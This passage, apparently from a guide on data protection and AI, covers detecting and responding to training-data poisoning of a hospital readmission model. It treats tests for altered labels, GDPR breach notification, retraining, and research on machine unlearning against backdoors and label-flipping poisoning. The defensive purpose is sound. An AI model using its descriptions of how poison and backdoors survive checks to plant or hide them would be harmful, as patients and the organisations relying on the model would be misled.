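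3. **Errors by group:** after training, the new version and the previous one score the same held-back discharges. If the new version misses far more readmissions in any large enough group of patients, the hospital doesn't use it until a doctor and an engineer have explained the difference.

The second test is unusually strong because another system contains the right answer. A lender could similarly compare "repaid" labels with bank payments. But false diagnoses that an attacker entered from the start would pass the first two tests, and a backdoor could pass all three. The engineers should state these limits in their report, and the DPIA should include them.

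A failed third test can also have an innocent cause. Suppose the nurses' calls keep many heart patients from coming back. The hospital correctly labels them "not readmitted", and the next version of the model learns that such patients are at low risk. It now underestimates the risk for patients who need a call. An engineer looking only at the data might suspect sabotage, but a doctor who knew about the calls could explain the pattern.

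Four retrainings a year don't require four new DPIAs. If the tests pass, the engineers file their report and the assessment stands. The hospital could list the events that reopen it:

- a new contractor, or any other new source of records
- a change in who can edit labels
- a failed test that staff cannot explain within a week
- an unexplained rise in errors for one group of patients
- several deletion requests for records from the same source, since Di and colleagues showed that deletions can activate hidden poison
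- a plan to use the scores for something else, such as deciding who gets a place in a rehabilitation ward

### When poisoning is a personal data breach

Suppose the hospital introduces these tests only in October and runs the label comparison on the whole training set. It finds 180 heart failure patients labelled "not readmitted" who had come back, all in the batch added in July. The access log shows that one account at the contractor changed their labels over two evenings. The hospital has been using the July version of the model for 11 weeks.

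Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The 180 changes almost certainly qualify, because the labels are information about real patients and permission to enter labels does not include falsifying them. The training set is a copy, but the definition still applies because it covers personal data "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed", as ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* quotes it.

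Other kinds of poisoning fit the definition of a personal data breach less well. If the contractor's employee had added 180 invented patients, no real person's data would have changed. If a patient had lied to a doctor, the hospital would hold false data although nobody had breached its security. The model might do just as much harm in these cases, but the hospital might have no breach to report.

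The cause of an error can also decide whether it is a breach. *AI, Data and Breaches* (Brimsted, 2025), an article by a partner at the law firm Shoosmiths, lists data poisoning among the unfamiliar forms a breach can take. Brimsted adds that false AI output about a person could be a breach if it results from a breach of security rather than a model error. On this view, the low score that the July version gave a heart patient could be part of the breach, but not if it came from the effect of the nurses' calls. The privacy team therefore needs the engineers' findings before it can answer the legal question.

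Article 33 requires the hospital to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The hospital can supply details in stages. It must also document every breach, even one it doesn't have to report. If the contractor discovers the changes first, it must tell the hospital without undue delay.

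A few mismatched labels would probably not be enough to make the hospital aware of a breach, but the log of 180 changes from one account probably would. The definition of a breach includes accidental alteration, so the hospital doesn't have to prove a motive before it reports. The main danger is that an engineer corrects the labels, retrains the model and tells nobody. That might repair the model, but the hospital could miss the reporting deadline, and failure to report can lead to a penalty, according to Michalsons' *EDPB publishes guidelines on personal data breach notifications*. The DPIA should therefore require engineers to tell the privacy team the same day they find changes they can't explain.

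Article 34 requires the hospital to tell the data subjects without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to people, with exceptions, such as when the hospital has since taken measures that make the high risk unlikely. The 180 patients whose records someone altered are data subjects. But the people in most danger are the heart failure patients who have gone home since July, perhaps 400, who may have gone without a call because of a falsely low score. It is unclear whether Article 34 covers them, since nobody altered their records. The hospital has a medical reason to contact them anyway. It could score them all again with a trusted version of the model and have nurses call those whose July scores were too low.

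The reporting rules may change. According to Lewis Silkin, the negotiating position that EU member states agreed in October 2026 would require an organisation to notify the authority only if a high risk was likely, and would give it 96 hours to do so. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that this was still a proposal in late November. The extra day would help engineers establish the cause. But a hospital that caught the 180 false labels before training would probably no longer have to report them, so authorities would learn less about attempted poisoning.

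### Retraining from a clean version

The quickest repair is to go back to the April version of the model. CNIL suggests preparing such a rollback plan in advance. Before the engineers restore that version, they should run the label comparison on the April training set, because the same employee may have altered earlier batches.

The hospital can then train a new version. The admissions log records what happened to the 180 patients, so staff can correct the labels instead of deleting the records. This keeps the heart failure patients in the training set, and the GDPR requires accurate data in any case. Training a simple model on 60,000 rows should not take long.

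Retraining doesn't work if staff have missed some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that the remaining poisoned records put the trigger back into the new model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) expresses the problem as a fraction:

γ = harmful records found ÷ all harmful records

Suppose the employee also entered false diagnoses for 60 other patients, which the label comparison cannot detect. The hospital has found 180 of 240 harmful records, so γ is 0.75, and the new version will still learn from the other 60. The hospital cannot calculate γ because it doesn't know the total number of harmful records. It should therefore test the new version for errors by group before using it, and closely review everything else the employee entered.

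### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular records without retraining it, which could save the developer of a large language model a great deal of money. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each one the exact set of poisoned records and up to 10 per cent of the computation used for the original training.

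The tests used an image model trained on 50,000 photographs and a small language model trained on 25,000 film reviews. None of the eight methods consistently matched retraining. The table covers seven of them and shows the image model's accuracy after an attack that used 1,250 poisoned photographs to lower the model's overall performance.

| Repair | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
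| Retraining without the poisoned photographs | 89.2% |
| Further training on the other photographs | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new copy of the model to keep some of the original's behaviour and drop the rest | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Three other methods (gradient ascent, noisy gradient descent and NegGrad+) | 10%, the same as guessing |

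Further training on clean photographs repaired most of the general damage but usually failed against targeted attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested two explanations on simpler models. Poisoned records moved the parameters further than the same number of ordinary records did, and in directions that training on clean records hardly affected. The second explanation fits the lender's backdoor, which further training on ordinary loan files may leave in place.

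The study also contains a warning for privacy staff. Developers often use membership inference to check whether a model has forgotten a record, and most of the eight methods did well on that test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive one. They had added random noise, ξ, to some training records and kept a copy of it. After unlearning, they calculated a score for each of these records:

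I = (g · ξ) ÷ (s × ‖g‖)

Here g describes how the model's error changes when the original record is altered slightly, and s is the strength of the noise. If the noise has no remaining effect on the model, the scores average about zero. The test showed that no method had completely removed the influence of the altered records. A privacy team that accepted the membership test as proof of deletion could approve a model that was still poisoned.

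Later results are mixed. According to *MUBox* (2025), how well unlearning works can vary significantly with the type and setting of the attack, even if the developer has already identified the poisoned data. In its tests on flipped labels, the kind of poisoning in the readmission example, one method kept the model accurate with 2,500 poisoned records but not with 5,000. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports that unlearning restored 92 to 96 per cent of the normal behaviour of poisoned models that summarise text, while retraining restored all of it in about 18 minutes. For federated learning, *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) describes a method that raised a poisoned image model's accuracy from 31.3 to 82.2 per cent, close to the result of retraining. These studies suggest that unlearning can work well in particular cases, but they don't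 overturn the earlier finding by Pawelczyk and colleagues because they used different models and attacks.

Unlearning may be the only option if the training data no longer exist. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, describe a method for image models that doesn't need the original data. The investigator makes a small set of new images with the same fault, such as the attacker's trigger and false label, and briefly trains the poisoned model on them. This makes the fault worse and shows which way it moves the parameters. The investigator then moves them in the opposite direction:

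θ(repaired) = θ(poisoned) − α × (θ(worse) − θ(poisoned))

For a backdoor, α is the smallest value tried that reduces the attack's success rate on the new images to 1 per cent or less. The method almost eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to false labels. But the investigator must know the trigger, or at least the type of fault, before starting.

The hospital has little reason to use unlearning on its readmission model, because it still has the data and can retrain the model with little effort. It might consider unlearning for an X-ray model whose training images it has already deleted. If it does, it should test whether the original attack still works on the repaired model, as well as checking the model's general accuracy.

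### Objections to dividing the work

If two teams share a task, each may assume the other is doing it. The privacy officer could write "engineers check labels" in the DPIA, while the engineers assume the contractor checks its own work. The EDPB's notes suggest recording roles in a RACI matrix, a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The lead engineer could be responsible for running the tests and the medical director accountable for approving each version. They would consult the security staff and inform the privacy team.

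A matrix doesn't ensure that anyone does the work, and the medical director could approve four reports a year without reading them. Brimsted argues that senior management cannot delegate responsibility for these risks to data scientists or software engineers. The data protection officer would be a poor choice of owner because the officer has to monitor the hospital's compliance independently. The hospital could instead make the tests binding by having the software block a new version until the medical director has approved a complete report.

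Little has been published on how organisations carry out DPIAs in practice. CNIL says that designers of AI systems too often overlook security, but gives no figures. The fine against FC Barcelona over its DPIA is a single case, and cases that end in a fine are a poor guide to ordinary practice. No study was found that compares a divided check with one done by privacy staff or security staff alone, so the argument for dividing the work rests mainly on who has the necessary skills and when the records arrive.

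In a small organisation, one person may have to do all of this work. In a clinic with 12 employees, the practice manager might write the DPIA, look after the computers and approve the model. Brimsted accepts that smaller companies may struggle to get expert advice on AI, suggests regulators' guidance, universities and consultants as sources, and notes that the UK's ICO and some EU authorities offer voluntary audits.

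The clinic could still keep a dated copy of each quarter's records and have someone from another practice compare a sample of the labels with the appointment book. If it buys its model, it will depend mostly on the supplier. Brimsted recommends agreeing in advance when each side must tell the other about a suspected incident. The clinic could also ask for test results after every update, though it might need outside help to interpret them.
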